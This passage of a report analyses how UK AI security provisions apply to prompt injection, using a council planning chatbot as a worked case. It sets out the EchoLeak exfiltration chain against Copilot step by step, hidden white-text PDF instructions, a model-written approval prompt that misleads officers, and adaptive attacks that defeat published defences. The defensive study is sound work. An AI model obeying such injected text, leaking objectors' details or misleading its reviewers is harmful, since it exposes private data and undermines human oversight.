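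An assessor can test the third column on a copy of the system by removing one permission at a time and running the council's normal tasks. If the tasks still work, the council should explain why the system needs that permission. Logs of tool use are an easier first check, since a permission that nobody has used for six months is probably unnecessary. The assessor should also read the permissions directly from the database and mail server, because the council's list may show what someone intended to grant rather than what the system actually has.

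Write access clearly fails provision 2.6. Access to contact details and email is harder to judge, because the system needs both to send meeting notices. An assessor checking the table row by row would find a legitimate reason for each, but the two together are enough for the planning attack.

ETSI's guide partly addresses this. It recommends examining what would happen if the chatbot used its integrations in the wrong order or for unintended purposes, and assessing "all possible model states, not just the designed or expected ones". A council that followed this advice would find the dangerous combination of permissions, but the provision would still allow it to record the risk and leave both in place.

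### Permissions for each task

The usual way to meet 2.6 is to grant the chatbot a fixed set of permissions that covers everything it might have to do. The alternative is to grant permissions for one task at a time.

If an AI system always has the permissions needed for all its tasks, an attack is possible if those permissions include every one the attack needs. If permissions are set per task, the attack is possible only if the current task's permissions include every one it needs. When an officer asks for a summary, the system has access to neither contact details nor email, so the hidden line in the PDF cannot make it use either.

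The software has to fix the permissions before the model reads any untrusted content, for instance when the officer presses a button marked "Summarise". If the model could request more tools after reading the PDF, the applicant could influence the request.

Per-task permissions do not help when the task itself needs all the access an attack would use. The chatbot needs contact details and email to prepare meeting notices, and a hidden instruction in an objection letter could make it misuse both. The council therefore needs to limit where the data can go during that task, such as by using software that sends each notice only to the address on file.

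Provision 2.6 probably allows a fixed set of permissions with a reason for each. It contains nothing about timing, and most engineers would read it as a rule about how to configure an account. "As required for functionality" could instead mean the functionality in use at the time, which would require permissions to change with the task, and ETSI's guide recommends "granular" access policies. An assessor who wants to require such changes would do better to argue from 2.2 (5.1.2-2), the duty to withstand attacks.

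### EchoLeak: a test case for 2.6

EchoLeak, mentioned earlier, made Microsoft 365 Copilot leak the internal material it uses to answer employees' questions. Ravia (2025), in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*, describes how researchers at the security company Aim did it:

1. The attacker sends an employee a long email with sections on topics such as onboarding and leave. Each section repeats the same instructions, so that Copilot is likely to retrieve the email for many different questions.
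2. The instructions read as though they were meant for the employee and never mention AI. Microsoft's injection classifier lets them through.
3. The employee later asks Copilot an ordinary question. Copilot retrieves the email along with internal material.
4. The model follows the instructions, takes the most sensitive information it has in front of it, and puts that information into the web address of an image.
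5. Copilot's software normally removes links and images that point outside the organisation, but misses an alternative way of writing them.
6. The employee's browser loads images only from approved domains. One of these, a Microsoft Teams service, fetches other addresses on request, and so delivers the data to the attacker's server.

Aim reported the flaw to Microsoft in January 2025, and Microsoft finished the patch in May, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot*. GCVE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025) lists severity scores of 9.3 out of 10 from Microsoft and 7.5 from the US National Vulnerability Database. Ravia reports that Microsoft confirmed the flaw affected no customers.

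Copilot would probably have met provision 2.6. It could read the employee's mailbox, stored files, internal sites and Teams chats, but it needed that access to answer questions from those sources, which is its purpose. Microsoft had evidently considered the risk as well, since the attack had to get past a classifier, link removal and a list of approved domains. The data left through an image that the employee's own browser loaded. That is hardly a permission "granted to the AI system on other systems", so the most important gap seems to fall outside the provision.

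An assessor could reach the opposite conclusion by reading "functionality" narrowly, since answering a question about annual leave does not require a stranger's email and confidential files in the same prompt. They could also reach it by judging the risk assessment inadequate because it missed the Teams service. But that criticism is too easy to make in hindsight, and 2.6 does not say how thorough the assessment must be.

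Ravia calls the problem an "LLM scope violation" and considers it a breach of least privilege, because instructions in an email from outside the organisation led Copilot to use data from inside it. This reading applies least privilege to the source of an instruction, whereas Provision 2.6 applies it to the AI system as a whole. Copilot was entitled to read both the email and the files.

As far as Ravia knew, customers had no administrator setting that would have prevented the attack. Microsoft describes sensitivity labels and data loss policies that can keep Copilot away from particular files, which could have limited what an attacker could steal but not stopped the theft. A company using Copilot would be a System Operator with its own duty under provision 2.6, and it could have met that duty well and still been exposed.

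Microsoft generally prefers deterministic defences, which rule out a particular attack whatever the model does, to probabilistic ones, which make it less likely. After an earlier report of data leaking through images, it blocked that route and looked for variants. EchoLeak shows how hard it is to find them all. In June 2026 Microsoft disclosed another flaw in the same product that let an unauthorised attacker obtain information (*M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability*, 2026).

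### Designs that keep untrusted content away from privileged actions

A developer can build the system so that untrusted content never decides what the system does, instead of closing attack routes one by one. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) describes six designs based on the rule that once an agent has read untrusted input, that input must not be able to trigger any action with harmful side effects. The designs deliberately limit the range of tasks an agent can perform.

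| Design | How the council could use it | What hostile text could still do |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never reads the results | Nothing through a document, because the model reads none |
| Plan, then execute | The model lists its tool calls before it reads the PDF | Change the wording of an email that is already in the plan |
| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each letter and returns only "objects" or "supports"; ordinary software counts the answers | Get its own letter counted wrongly |
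| Dual LLM | A model without tools reads the PDF; a model with tools handles the result without seeing it | Distort the result |
| Code, then execute | The model writes a short program for the task before any untrusted text arrives | Distort the values the program handles |
| Context minimisation | The software turns a resident's question into a database query, then deletes the question before the model replies | Affect which query runs |

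Debenedetti and colleagues combined the dual-LLM and code-writing designs in a system called CaMeL in 2025. *CaMeLoT* (2026) gives a clear account of how it works. A planning model sees only the user's request and writes a program in a restricted form of Python. For a summary, the program might be:

```
doc = read_pdf(case)
summary = reader_model("Summarise this", doc)
show(officer, summary)
```

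An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and calls the tools. The reader model has no tools, and the planning model never receives the reader's output. The hidden line in the PDF can therefore change the value of `summary`, but it can't add a database query or an email.

That protects the sequence of actions but not the data passing through them, so CaMeL also labels each value with its source and with the people who may read it. Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, set out the rules for combining labels in systems of this type. If software derives a value from two others, only people who could read both may read the result. Let O be the planning officers and a the applicant. The applicant wrote the PDF, so its readers are O ∪ {a}, while the readers of the contact details are O. For text derived from both:

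(O ∪ {a}) ∩ O = O

The applicant is not in O. In the scheme that Kolluri and colleagues describe, an email can go out if the decision to send it came from a trusted source or if every recipient is allowed to read its contents. An email prompted by the hidden instruction meets neither condition, so the software blocks it or refers it to a person.

If an officer had asked for an email to the applicant, the decision to send it would count as trusted, but an attacker could still try to use hostile text to insert a telephone number into the body. Labels therefore don't replace the narrower permissions in the council's table, and the model that drafts the email should never receive contact details.

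### What these designs cost

The reported loss of usefulness from these defences varies a good deal. Most of the evaluations use AgentDojo, a benchmark of office, banking, travel and messaging tasks with planted injections. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) reports that CaMeL stops nearly all the attacks in the benchmark with comparable task performance. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026), which extends the design to several cooperating agents, describes it as much more secure than restricting the list of tools or marking untrusted text, with a fairly modest loss of usefulness. But Garby and Gordon (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, found that turning on CaMeL's policy checks halved its usefulness on the banking tasks. Kolluri and colleagues put the loss from deterministic defences at up to 30% of task completion.

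Part of the disagreement comes from what researchers count as a failure. Kolluri and colleagues point out that earlier evaluations gave protected agents no human help, so any blocked action could make a task fail, while unprotected agents ran as if a person had approved every action. Many products already ask the user before any significant action. Compared with those products, a protected agent has an advantage because it needs to ask only when an action breaks a policy.

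They tested this by counting the approvals agents needed on completed tasks. Basic labelling reduced the number by a factor of up to 1.5 without reducing how many tasks were completed. Their own agent, which takes the policies into account when planning, reduced it by a factor of up to 1.9.

Other work in 2026 has focused on security proofs. Garby and Gordon used a computer to check the proofs for their agent, which resisted attack in all but two of 1,296 attacked runs and was about as useful on the banking tasks as CaMeL with its checks turned off. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) proposes a standard that would suit an assessor. It compares the agent with a hypothetical one that has the same plan and the same monitor on its tool calls, but whose model never obeys untrusted content. The test is whether an attacker can achieve more against the real agent than against the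 hypothetical one.

Such guarantees depend on correct labels and policies. If the council labelled its case database as trusted because it is internal, the applicants' letters in it would count as trusted too, and the proof would not protect against them. Some requests are also difficult for any system that plans in advance. *PlanGuard* (2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to pay the bill in an email. The planner can confirm that the user wanted a payment, but not that the amount or the account number is right.

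The council has a fairly strong case for separation. Officers mostly want summaries and standard letters, which a system can plan without reading the file, and a leaked telephone number does more harm than a request the chatbot can't handle. Separation would make an agent much less useful if it had to act on whatever arrived in an inbox.

The provisions do not require this kind of design, and the word "separation" in 6.3 applies only to development environments. A council could cite a CaMeL-style system as good evidence under 2.2 and 2.6, but an assessor could not fail another council under 2.6 just for giving one model both the PDF and the email tool.

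### Approval before an action or cancellation after it

Where the council can't remove a permission or isolate it, it can put a person in between. Under 4.1 (5.1.4-1), Developers and/or System Operators should build in and maintain capabilities for human oversight. For a chatbot that takes actions on its own, ETSI's guide distinguishes two types of control:

- **Override:** The chatbot acts, and a person can cancel the action afterwards. ETSI's examples are booking appointments and ordering office supplies, where the impact is low to moderate.
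- **Manual release:** Nothing happens until a person has reviewed and approved it. ETSI's example is a feature that offers customers personalised packages, which carries high legal and reputational risk.

Impact is a sensible test, but the council should also ask whether it can undo the action and whether anyone would notice it in time. Nobody can recall a sent email, and in the planning attack the officer wouldn't notice it because they see only a normal summary. A person therefore needs to approve email to outside addresses before it is sent. Site visit bookings could have an override, with a cap on their number so that an injected instruction can't fill the calendar.

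The council's threat model lists officer approval as a control, so the conditional duty in 4.3 (5.1.4-3) applies. Perversely, a council that let its chatbot send email unsupervised would avoid that duty, but would still have to explain under 2.2 what other control stopped the attack.

### What an approval request should show

Under 4.2 (5.1.4-2), Developers should make it easy for people to assess the outputs they are responsible for. ETSI's guide adds that systems should encourage rigorous assessment and not condition people "to simply click an approve button".

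The guide's example for 4.3 could cause trouble in an injection attack. For a chatbot that sorts cases by urgency, it suggests giving reviewers a summary of the chatbot's reasoning. If the model has followed a hidden instruction, the same instruction can influence that summary. The planning chatbot might ask:

> To finish the summary you requested, I need to send a routine confirmation to the applicant. Approve?

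Ordinary software should write the request instead, from the tool call itself and from the task the officer chose:

> **Email to an outside address**
> Recipient: the applicant
> Contents: 14 names, 14 home addresses and 14 telephone numbers from the case database (full text below)
> Task you selected: summarise the application. This task does not normally send email.

The officer can judge this request without knowing anything about prompt injection. The software could instead block such an email, which would be better for personal data that should never leave the council.

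### How well people use approval prompts

Requiring approval offers little protection if people stop reading what they approve. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn that tired or overloaded reviewers may approve unsafe actions. Microsoft is more positive. It relies on the user's consent where it can't sufficiently detect or mitigate an attack in other ways, and considers this potentially very effective despite the inconvenience. For example, Copilot can draft an email in Outlook, but the user has to approve and send it. Neither source gives figures for how often people catch a malicious request.

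Kolluri and colleagues give figures for the number of interruptions. They ran their tests without attacks and assumed that a person would approve every request on a successful task. Their results are good evidence that better design can reduce the number of approval requests. People probably read five requests a day more carefully than fifty, but they did not test this.

One of their methods for reducing approval prompts would be risky for the council. It lets a user *endorse* untrusted data, which the agent then treats as trusted. In their example, an email contains a ten-item to-do list, and one endorsement replaces ten approvals. If an officer endorsed the applicant's PDF after looking at it on screen, the agent would trust the white text too. Officers should endorse only the text that the software extracted, and only when they can read all of it. For most planning files, approving individual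 emails is safer.

An advantage of the drafting approach is that it does not rely on officers staying alert to pop-ups. Opening a draft, choosing the recipient and pressing "send" is a familiar task, and an email the officer never asked for will look odd in the drafts folder. However, this takes longer than pressing a single approval button, which is presumably why suppliers prefer the button.

### What "verify" requires in 4.3

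Organisations that rely on human oversight shall "design, develop, verify and maintain technical measures to reduce the risk through such oversight". Assessors could disagree about what they have to check.

On a narrow reading, it is only the technical measure, here the approval gate. The council would have to show that the software can't send an email without approval, and that nobody can change the recipient or text between approval and sending. An assessor can check both in an afternoon on a test copy. The assessor should also switch off the approval service and confirm that emails stop, since some software carries on when a check is unavailable.

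On a broader reading, the council must also show that the gate reduces the risk. Even a gate that works perfectly would not do so if officers approved every request without checking it. The phrase "to reduce the risk through such oversight" supports this reading, as does ETSI's advice to test regularly how accurate people's oversight decisions are, although the guide gives that advice under 4.1. The broader reading seems right, but a supplier that had tested only its software could plausibly argue that it had complied.

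To test officers' decisions, the council could plant harmless requests that resemble an attack among the genuine ones, with invented objectors and a mailbox that it controls. Small tests prove less than they appear to. If officers reject all n planted requests, the highest miss rate still consistent with that result, at 95% confidence, is:

1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For 10 requests that is about 26%, for 30 about 10%, and for 100 about 3%. Officers who catch all ten could therefore still miss one attack in four. The calculation also holds only if they behave as they would on a normal day, so the council should spread the requests over several months and not announce the dates. It should also include genuine requests, because an officer who rejects everything would otherwise get a perfect score.

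The duty falls on "Developers and/or System Operators", so each can easily leave the work to the other. A supplier can test the approval gate, but only the council can test its officers at their usual workload. The contract should state who runs which tests. "Maintain" means repeating the tests when the approval screen changes or the number of requests rises sharply.

The council should decide before the test what result would be unacceptable. If officers approved three of 30 planted requests to send out contact details, more training might help for a while, but removing the chatbot's access to those details would be more reliable.

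## Testing whether the system withstands attack

Planted approval requests show how well officers catch an attack that reaches them. The council also needs to know how often a hostile document gets that far and what it can do without approval. Provision 2.2 (5.1.2-2) requires Developers and System Operators to ensure that their systems are "designed and implemented to withstand adversarial AI attacks" and to cope with unexpected inputs and system failures. This is the broadest duty that applies to prompt injection, and probably the hardest to audit.

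### What "withstand" means

On a strict reading, a system withstands attacks only if every attack fails. No current language model system that reads untrusted content meets that standard, so an assessor applying it would fail every chatbot that reads documents. DSIT can hardly have intended this, since it accepts in provision 3.4 (5.1.3-4) that a higher level of risk will remain in AI systems despite controls.

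On a loose reading, the duty requires only some effort to resist attacks. It sets no maximum attack success rate (the share of attempts that achieve the attacker's goal) and doesn't specify how skilled or persistent an attacker the system must resist. A supplier that installed one weak filter could say it had designed its chatbot to withstand attacks.

A reading between these two fits the text better. The duty covers AI *systems*, which must withstand "AI system failure" as well as attacks. A system can withstand its own failure only by limiting the consequences, so it seems reasonable to read "withstand" the same way for attacks. ETSI's guide supports this reading by recommending defence in depth for 2.2. If the model obeys the hidden line in the PDF but the software can't send objectors' details, the system has withstood that attack.

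The assessor can then check, for each harm in the threat model, what would prevent it once the model has followed an injected instruction. There may be an effective safeguard against the email. The only protections against a summary that omits objections may be the model's own resistance to injection and an officer who reads the originals, so the assessor has to consider how often attacks succeed.

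ETSI also recommends documenting each control and linking it to test cases that check whether it works. An assessor can pick a control from the design and ask to see its test.

### What the testing provisions require

Under 9.1 (5.2.5-1), Developers shall ensure that everything they release to System Operators or End-users has "been tested as part of a security assessment process". Under 9.2 (5.2.5-2), System Operators shall conduct testing before deployment, with support from Developers. Neither provision specifies which attacks to try or what result to achieve. Provision 9.2 doesn't mention security, so testing how many officers can use the chatbot at once would satisfy its literal wording.

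Neither provision requires the system to pass the tests. A council could learn that the PDF attack works, file the report and go live, and it would still have done the testing required. An assessor would have to object under provision 2.2 instead.

ETSI's guide is much more specific. Its chatbot example for 9.1 recommends testing for indirect injection through PDF uploads and adding the same attack to the annual penetration test, in which hired specialists try to break in. This matches the planning attack almost exactly. However, the guide bases the scope of testing on the threat model, so a council that left prompt injection out of its threat model could also leave it out of its tests. For 9.2, the guide suggests automated tests against common attack patterns from OWASP's list. These help detect when an update has broken something, but they use well-known attacks.

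Provision 9.2.1 (5.2.5-2.1) recommends independent security testers with skills relevant to the AI system. ETSI suggests accredited external penetration testers. Neither the Code nor the April 2025 specification defines "independent". A council employee from outside the chatbot team might qualify, but the supplier's own security staff probably shouldn't if the council is relying on their results. Skills may matter more than independence. A firm that mostly tests websites could run a list of old injections, see them all fail and report no problems. The assessor should ask to see an attack that the testers wrote for this chatbot.

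Under 9.3 (5.2.5-3), Developers should share their findings with System Operators. In one of ETSI's examples, a fraud-detection company tells customers that its system rejects fewer attacks when a transaction involves a vendor the user has paid before. This is a good model because it shows customers which transactions need closer checking, which an overall score would not.

Although 9.3 is only a recommendation, the duty to disclose unresolved threats under 3.2 (5.1.3-2) makes part of it compulsory when an injection works in testing. The supplier could still withhold the success rate and the text of the attack, so a customer who wants them should require them in the contract.

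### Testing again when something changes

Provision 7.3 (5.2.3-3) requires Developers and System Operators to "re-run evaluations on released models that they intend on using". Read literally, this prevents a council from relying on the model company's figures. But the chatbot example in ETSI's guide allows an organisation either to consult external evaluations or to conduct its own tests. If a council had only read the system card (the report on testing that a company publishes with a model), one assessor could therefore fail it under the provision while another accepted it under the guide.

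The stricter reading fits the verb, since reading about a test is not the same as re-running it. It is also preferable in practice because published figures may describe a different configuration. According to SC Media's *Cisco study finds major frontier models susceptible to multi-turn prompt injection attacks*, attacks spread over a conversation succeeded 88.3% of the time against xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast, and 43.5% of the time with the model's reasoning mode turned on.

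Under 11.2 (5.4.1-2), Developers should treat major system updates as new versions and test their security again. Neither document defines "major". If the council switches to a new model, 7.3 makes evaluation compulsory anyway. If it keeps the model and adds a tool or rewrites the system prompt, only the recommendation in 11.2 calls for new tests, although 3.1.1 (5.1.3-1.1) still requires threat modelling for any new risk. The council could list in advance the changes it will treat as major, and the list should include any new source of text.

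### The attacker missing from 9.4.1

Provision 9.4.1 (5.2.5-4.1), on unintended influence over the system, names only System Operators and End-users, so it does not cover an applicant who writes a document containing injected instructions but does not use the system. ETSI's guide does not cover this case either. It generally advises stopping Operators or End-users from adjusting inputs to influence outcomes. Its chatbot example mentions prompt injection but recommends guardrails instead of a way to evaluate outputs.

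The argument that the officer is an End-user whose request sets off the attack seems strained, because the applicant gains the influence and the officer loses it. The wording probably comes from the preceding provision, 9.4 (5.2.5-4), which concerns users who try to reverse engineer a model or its training data.

Because of this omission, a tester who followed 9.4.1 literally would type hostile messages into the chatbot and never upload a document. Results from one route poorly predict results from the other. The scores Cross reported for GPT-6 Sol imply a failure rate nearly 300 times as high for indirect injection as for direct injection.

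Even two kinds of typed attack can produce different results. Help Net Security's *Frontier AI models collapse under multi-turn AI attacks, Cisco finds* (2026) describes Cisco's tests of 15 commercial models with about 30,000 single messages and 1,456 longer conversations. The success rate against OpenAI's GPT-5.4 rose from 2.7% for single messages to 24.7% for conversations. For Amazon's Nova Micro, it fell from 64.9% to 30.9%, according to SC Media. The council should run conversational attacks on the chatbot that residents use, but these can't replace tests that deliver attacks through documents.

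### A test plan for the planning chatbot

The following hypothetical plan assumes a separate copy of the system, with invented objectors and a mail server that delivers nothing externally.

| Element | Plan |
|---|---|
| Attacker goals | Obtain objectors' contact details; leave objections out of a summary; put a false statement in a summary; change a case record |
| Entry points | Visible and hidden text in PDFs; text in scanned images; objection letters; old files in the case database; the residents' chat |
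| Fixed attacks | 300 different documents, based on published attacks and rewritten to suit planning cases, each tried once |
| Adaptive attacks | Two skilled testers for ten days, with full details of the defences and the result of every attempt |
| Repeats | 20 further runs of each attack that works, to see how reliable it is |
| Success in obtaining data | The test mail server receives the details, or they appear anywhere else the attacker could read them |
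| Success in distorting a summary | A person finds an objection missing or a false statement added, using a list prepared before the test |
| Effect on normal use | 200 ordinary requests with the same settings, including letters that contain innocent instructions |
| Controls | One run with everything on, then further runs with one control off at a time |
| Records | Model version, system prompt, tools, settings and the full text of every attack |

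In an adaptive attack, the attacker adjusts their method to the defence. Fixed attacks are easy to repeat after every change to the system, but adaptive attacks give a better idea of what a determined applicant could do.

The testers should record separately whether the model followed the injected instruction and whether any harm resulted. If the model often follows the instruction but the software always blocks the email, the council knows how much it depends on the software. The testers can find out which controls prevent harm by turning them off one at a time.

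Testers should judge an attack's success by what the system did, as far as possible, rather than by another model's opinion. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) warn in *The Attacker Moves Second* that hostile text can also fool automated raters, and they checked their successful attacks by hand.

The test includes ordinary requests because a chatbot that refused to read any document would resist every injection. If the council tightens a filter until no attack gets through, it should know how many genuine applications the filter now blocks.

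### What 300 failed attacks prove

Suppose all 300 fixed attacks fail. The formula used for officers' miss rates also applies here. It assumes that each attempt succeeds with the same probability p, independently of the others, so the probability that all n attempts fail is (1 − p)ⁿ. The table gives the value of p for which this probability is 5%.

| Attempts, all unsuccessful | Highest success rate still consistent with the result |
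|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

A system that resists all 300 test attacks could therefore still have a true attack success rate of about 1%. If each of k independent attempts succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. At 1% per attempt, the chance over 200 attempts is 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 87%. With the two hostile documents a month assumed earlier, the council would face 24 attempts a year and a 21% chance of at least one success.

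Stronger assurance requires many more tests. To keep the chance that at least one of 200 attempts succeeds below 10%, the success rate per attempt must be below about 0.05%. To show that at 95% confidence, the council would need roughly 5,700 attempts with no successes. Software can run that many tests, but somebody has to write enough different attacks.

Independence is also hard to achieve. If the testers ran ten documents 30 times each, they would have 300 results but only ten independent attacks, for which the bound is about 26%.

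### Why these bounds fail against an attacker who adapts

The calculation treats attacks as random draws from a fixed pool. The test estimates the average success rate of attacks like those it includes, whereas an attacker looks for the attack with the highest success rate. An average of 1% could mean that every attack works once in 100 attempts, or that 1% of attacks work every time and the rest never do. In the second case, an applicant who finds one of the attacks that work can use it every time and pass the document on to others.

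Attackers also learn from failure, so their attempts aren't independent, and their hundredth will usually be better than their first. More tests from the same pool would narrow the bound but wouldn't bring it closer to what such an attacker can achieve.

A system that resists every attack in a test can still fail often against an attack designed for it. Anthropic commissioned a test of Auto Mode, a setting in its coding tool Claude Code that replaces many approval prompts with automatic safety checks. The testers ran 72 scenarios ten times each and recorded a 0.00% attack success rate. *The safety number that was zero until someone tried* (Heaton, 2026) reports that the security researcher Johann Rehberger then designed a targeted attack that worked about 60% to 80% of the time on a small sample. The upper bound on the success rate in the original test is 0.4% if the 720 runs are treated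 as independent, and 4% if only the 72 scenarios are counted. Both bounds may have been correct for attacks like those in the test.

Nasr and colleagues provide the broadest evidence on this point. They took 12 published defences against prompt injection or jailbreaks, most of which had originally reported success rates near zero, and attacked each with a method suited to it. Their automated attacks follow a loop. A program proposes some hostile text, scores the system's response, selects the most promising attempts and uses them to write new ones. Most of the defences fell to attacks that worked more than 90% of the time:

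- **Spotlighting**, which uses markers to help the model tell trusted text from untrusted text, and **prompt sandwiching**, which repeats the user's request after the untrusted content, both allowed as few as 1% of a benchmark's fixed attacks. Adaptive attacks succeeded more than 95% of the time.
- **MetaSecAlign**, which trains a model to resist injections, went from 2% to 96%.
- **ProtectAI's classifier** let through more than 90% of adaptive attacks. **PIGuard**, another detector, did somewhat better at 71%.
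- **MELON** runs the model a second time with a harmless request and flags any action that appears in both runs. Attackers who knew nothing about it succeeded 76% of the time. Those who knew how it worked reached 95%.

The researchers also held a competition with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. The automated search succeeded in 69% of a selected set of scenarios, while the human participants collectively succeeded in all of them.

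These attackers arguably had unrealistic advantages. They had plenty of computing power, and against the detectors they could see how confident each one was that a text was hostile. An applicant can't see the officer's screen, which probably makes the planning attack harder than these figures suggest, and a council needn't assume that every applicant will succeed nine times out of ten. But an applicant can rehearse against the same commercial model at home, and the MELON result suggests that keeping a defence secret helps only a little. The council's plan gives human testers details of all the defences because Nasr and colleagues recommend it.

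Their results are also limited in a way that helps the council, because all 12 defences tried to make the model resist or detect hostile text and none removed its access to data or tools. A chatbot that can't look up telephone numbers won't leak them, however good the attack is.

Nasr and colleagues conclude that the most a test can show is that testers tried hard to break a defence and failed, which doesn't prove the defence robust. For provision 2.2, the assessor should therefore give at least as much weight to how hard the testers tried as to the rate they report.

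### Attack success rates in 2026

Models have become much better at resisting indirect injection, but attack success rates still vary widely between models. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) reports on a public competition run by the security company Gray Swan. The 464 participants made 272,000 attempts against 13 models in 41 scenarios, trying to steer each agent without the user noticing. They succeeded 8,648 times, about 3% of attempts. The rate ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and every model failed at least once. Both models now have successors, so these rates are best used as a baseline.

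The system card for Claude Opus 5 gives newer figures from a Gray Swan benchmark, which contains 1,130 attacks across 28 scenarios, according to The Space Lab's *Claude Opus 5 Just Crushed AI Prompt Injection Attacks* (2026). Against Opus 5, attackers succeeded 0.2% of the time with one attempt and 2.0% with 15. After 15 attempts, the rate was 5.5% for the earlier Opus 4.8 and 20.0% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Choosing a model is therefore a security decision, although customers should remember that Anthropic published this comparison of its own models with a competitor's.

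If attempts were independent, a 0.2% success rate per attempt would give about a 3.0% chance of at least one success in 15 attempts, which is more than the reported 2.0%. Successes probably cluster, with a few attacks or scenarios working repeatedly and most hardly ever working. An attacker would then gain more from finding the right attack than from repeating an average one.

Anthropic's separate browser test is closer to a test of a whole system. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that, without added safeguards, 3.7% of attacks on Opus 5 succeeded, compared with 0.93% for Anthropic's Sonnet 5. On the Gray Swan benchmark, Opus 5 did better than Sonnet 5, which had an attack success rate of 5.9% after 15 attempts. With Auto Mode scanning incoming text and blocking dangerous actions, no attack on Opus 5 succeeded in 129 scenarios. That is a very good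 result, but if the scenarios count as independent attempts, it is still consistent with a true success rate of about 2.3%.

Automated attackers have also improved since the 2025 competition in which people beat the search program. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) describes a model that the company trained to attack other models while they learned to resist it. GPT-Red found successful indirect injections against GPT-5.1 in more scenarios than human testers did, according to The Hacker News' *OpenAI’s GPT-Red Automates Prompt Injection Testing to Harden GPT-5.6 Sol* (2026). After practising in simulation, it attacked a real vending machine run by an AI agent and achieved all three of its goals, including cutting the price of an expensive item to 50 cents. OpenAI keeps GPT-Red internal, so a council can't use it, but the council's attackers may eventually have something similar.

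OpenAI also notes that its latest models score so close to perfect on the commonly used robustness tests that the results reveal little. The fixed attacks in older benchmarks such as AgentDojo, which dates from 2024, are now of little use for testing current systems. A perfect score on them, offered as evidence for 9.1, shows only that a supplier's system resists attacks from two years ago. The tasks in such benchmarks remain useful if testers write new attacks for them.

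Recurring competitions deal with this problem by collecting new attacks. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), published in November by the AI company Reflection, lists six rounds of Gray Swan's competition between late 2025 and August 2026. The UK government's AI Security Institute, its US counterpart and several model companies helped to build the competition. Reflection is also co-sponsoring a three-week contest with prizes for indirect injections against production agents. This contest should be more realistic because entrants attack complete products.

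The newest models still have weaknesses. PromptArmor, which sells AI security services, reports in *FrontierBreach* that its benchmark has produced successful attacks on leading models from every provider, including Google's Gemini 4 Carbon. PromptArmor has a commercial interest in finding such attacks, but a working attack is still evidence that the model can fail.

### Judging the results under 2.2

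Suppose the council runs its plan and gets these invented results. None of the 300 fixed attacks obtains contact details. After a week, the testers write a PDF that makes the model request the details in 14 of 20 runs, but case queries no longer return them, so nothing leaks. When the testers turn that control off, the model drafts an email with the details and the software holds it for approval. The testers also write an objection letter that makes the model omit other objections from the summary in 12 of 20 runs, and no other control detects the omission.

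An assessor should accept that the system withstands the attack on contact details, even though the model fails 70% of the time. A supplier that reported only that failure rate would make the system look less secure than it is, and one that reported only the 300 fixed attacks would hide how much the system's security depends on a single database setting.

The distorted summaries are harder to judge. The council could point to its notice telling officers to read the original documents, and one assessor might accept that. Another could object that officers use summaries to avoid reading everything, and that a defence that fails in 12 of 20 runs does not withstand the attack. The second view seems stronger, but no provision sets a pass mark. The council could avoid the argument by having ordinary software list every objection in the file beside the summary, so that an officer can see when the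 summary omits one. It would then need to give the testers a few more days to try to get around the new control.

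## Logging and monitoring what the system does

More testing will reduce the number of successful attacks, but some will probably still work once the chatbot is live. The council then has to notice them, find out what happened and repair the damage. Six provisions deal with this:

- **12.1 (5.4.2-1):** System Operators shall log "system and user actions". The logs should help them show compliance, investigate incidents and fix vulnerabilities.
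- **12.2 (5.4.2-2):** System Operators should analyse their logs to check that models still produce the desired outputs and to detect anomalies and security breaches.
- **12.3 (5.4.2-3):** System Operators and Developers should monitor the internal states of their systems where this could help them address security threats.
- **12.4 (5.4.2-4):** Both should monitor performance over time, to detect changes in behaviour that could affect security.
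- **6.5 (5.2.2-5):** Both shall create, test and maintain an incident management plan and a recovery plan.
- **5.3.1 (5.2.1-3.1):** System Operators should ensure that they can restore a known good state.

Only 12.1 and 6.5 are compulsory, so an organisation can conform while recording events that nobody examines.

### Whether a prompt is an "action"

Neither the Code nor the April 2025 specification defines "action". An email the chatbot sends is clearly an action, and so is an officer's request for a summary. It is less clear whether the council must record the text the model read and wrote.

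The wording on logging became narrower as it changed from a recommendation to a requirement. The 2023 guidelines behind the Code, which the Australian Cyber Security Centre (2023) also publishes, recommend logging inputs such as queries and prompts. Under the UK government's draft of May 2024, System Operators *should* log "all inputs and outputs", while under the final Code they *shall* log actions.

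The stated purpose of 12.1 favours a reading that includes prompts, because nobody can investigate an injection properly without its text. A supplier could argue from the drafting history that DSIT chose to leave prompts out, but the UK Government's *Government response on AI cyber security* (2025) describes the change as slight and attributes it to confusion over the phrase "inputs and outputs". Tool calls, in which the model's output makes the software run another program, seem clearly covered, because a note to the definition of "prediction" in ETSI's specification lists actions among the outputs of an AI system.

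### What an investigation needs

| Record | What it shows | Whether 12.1 covers it |
|---|---|---|
| The officer's request, user ID and chosen task | What the officer wanted | Yes, as a user action |
| Each document retrieved, with its source, upload date and hash | Where a hostile instruction could have come from | Probably for the retrieval; arguable for the source |
| The exact prompt, including text extracted from files | Whether a hidden line reached the model | Arguable |
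| Each output of the model | How the model responded | Arguable |
| Each tool call and its arguments (such as an email's recipient and text) | What data the model requested and where it tried to send it | Yes for the call; probably for the arguments |
| The result of each call, including failures | What data came back or went out | Probably |
| Officers' approvals and refusals | Whether a person allowed the action | Yes, as a user action |
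| Versions of the model, system prompt, tools and settings | How to reproduce the event | No, but 2.3 (5.1.2-3) covers much of this |

The records also need a shared identifier, so that an investigator can match an email to the request and the document that came before it.

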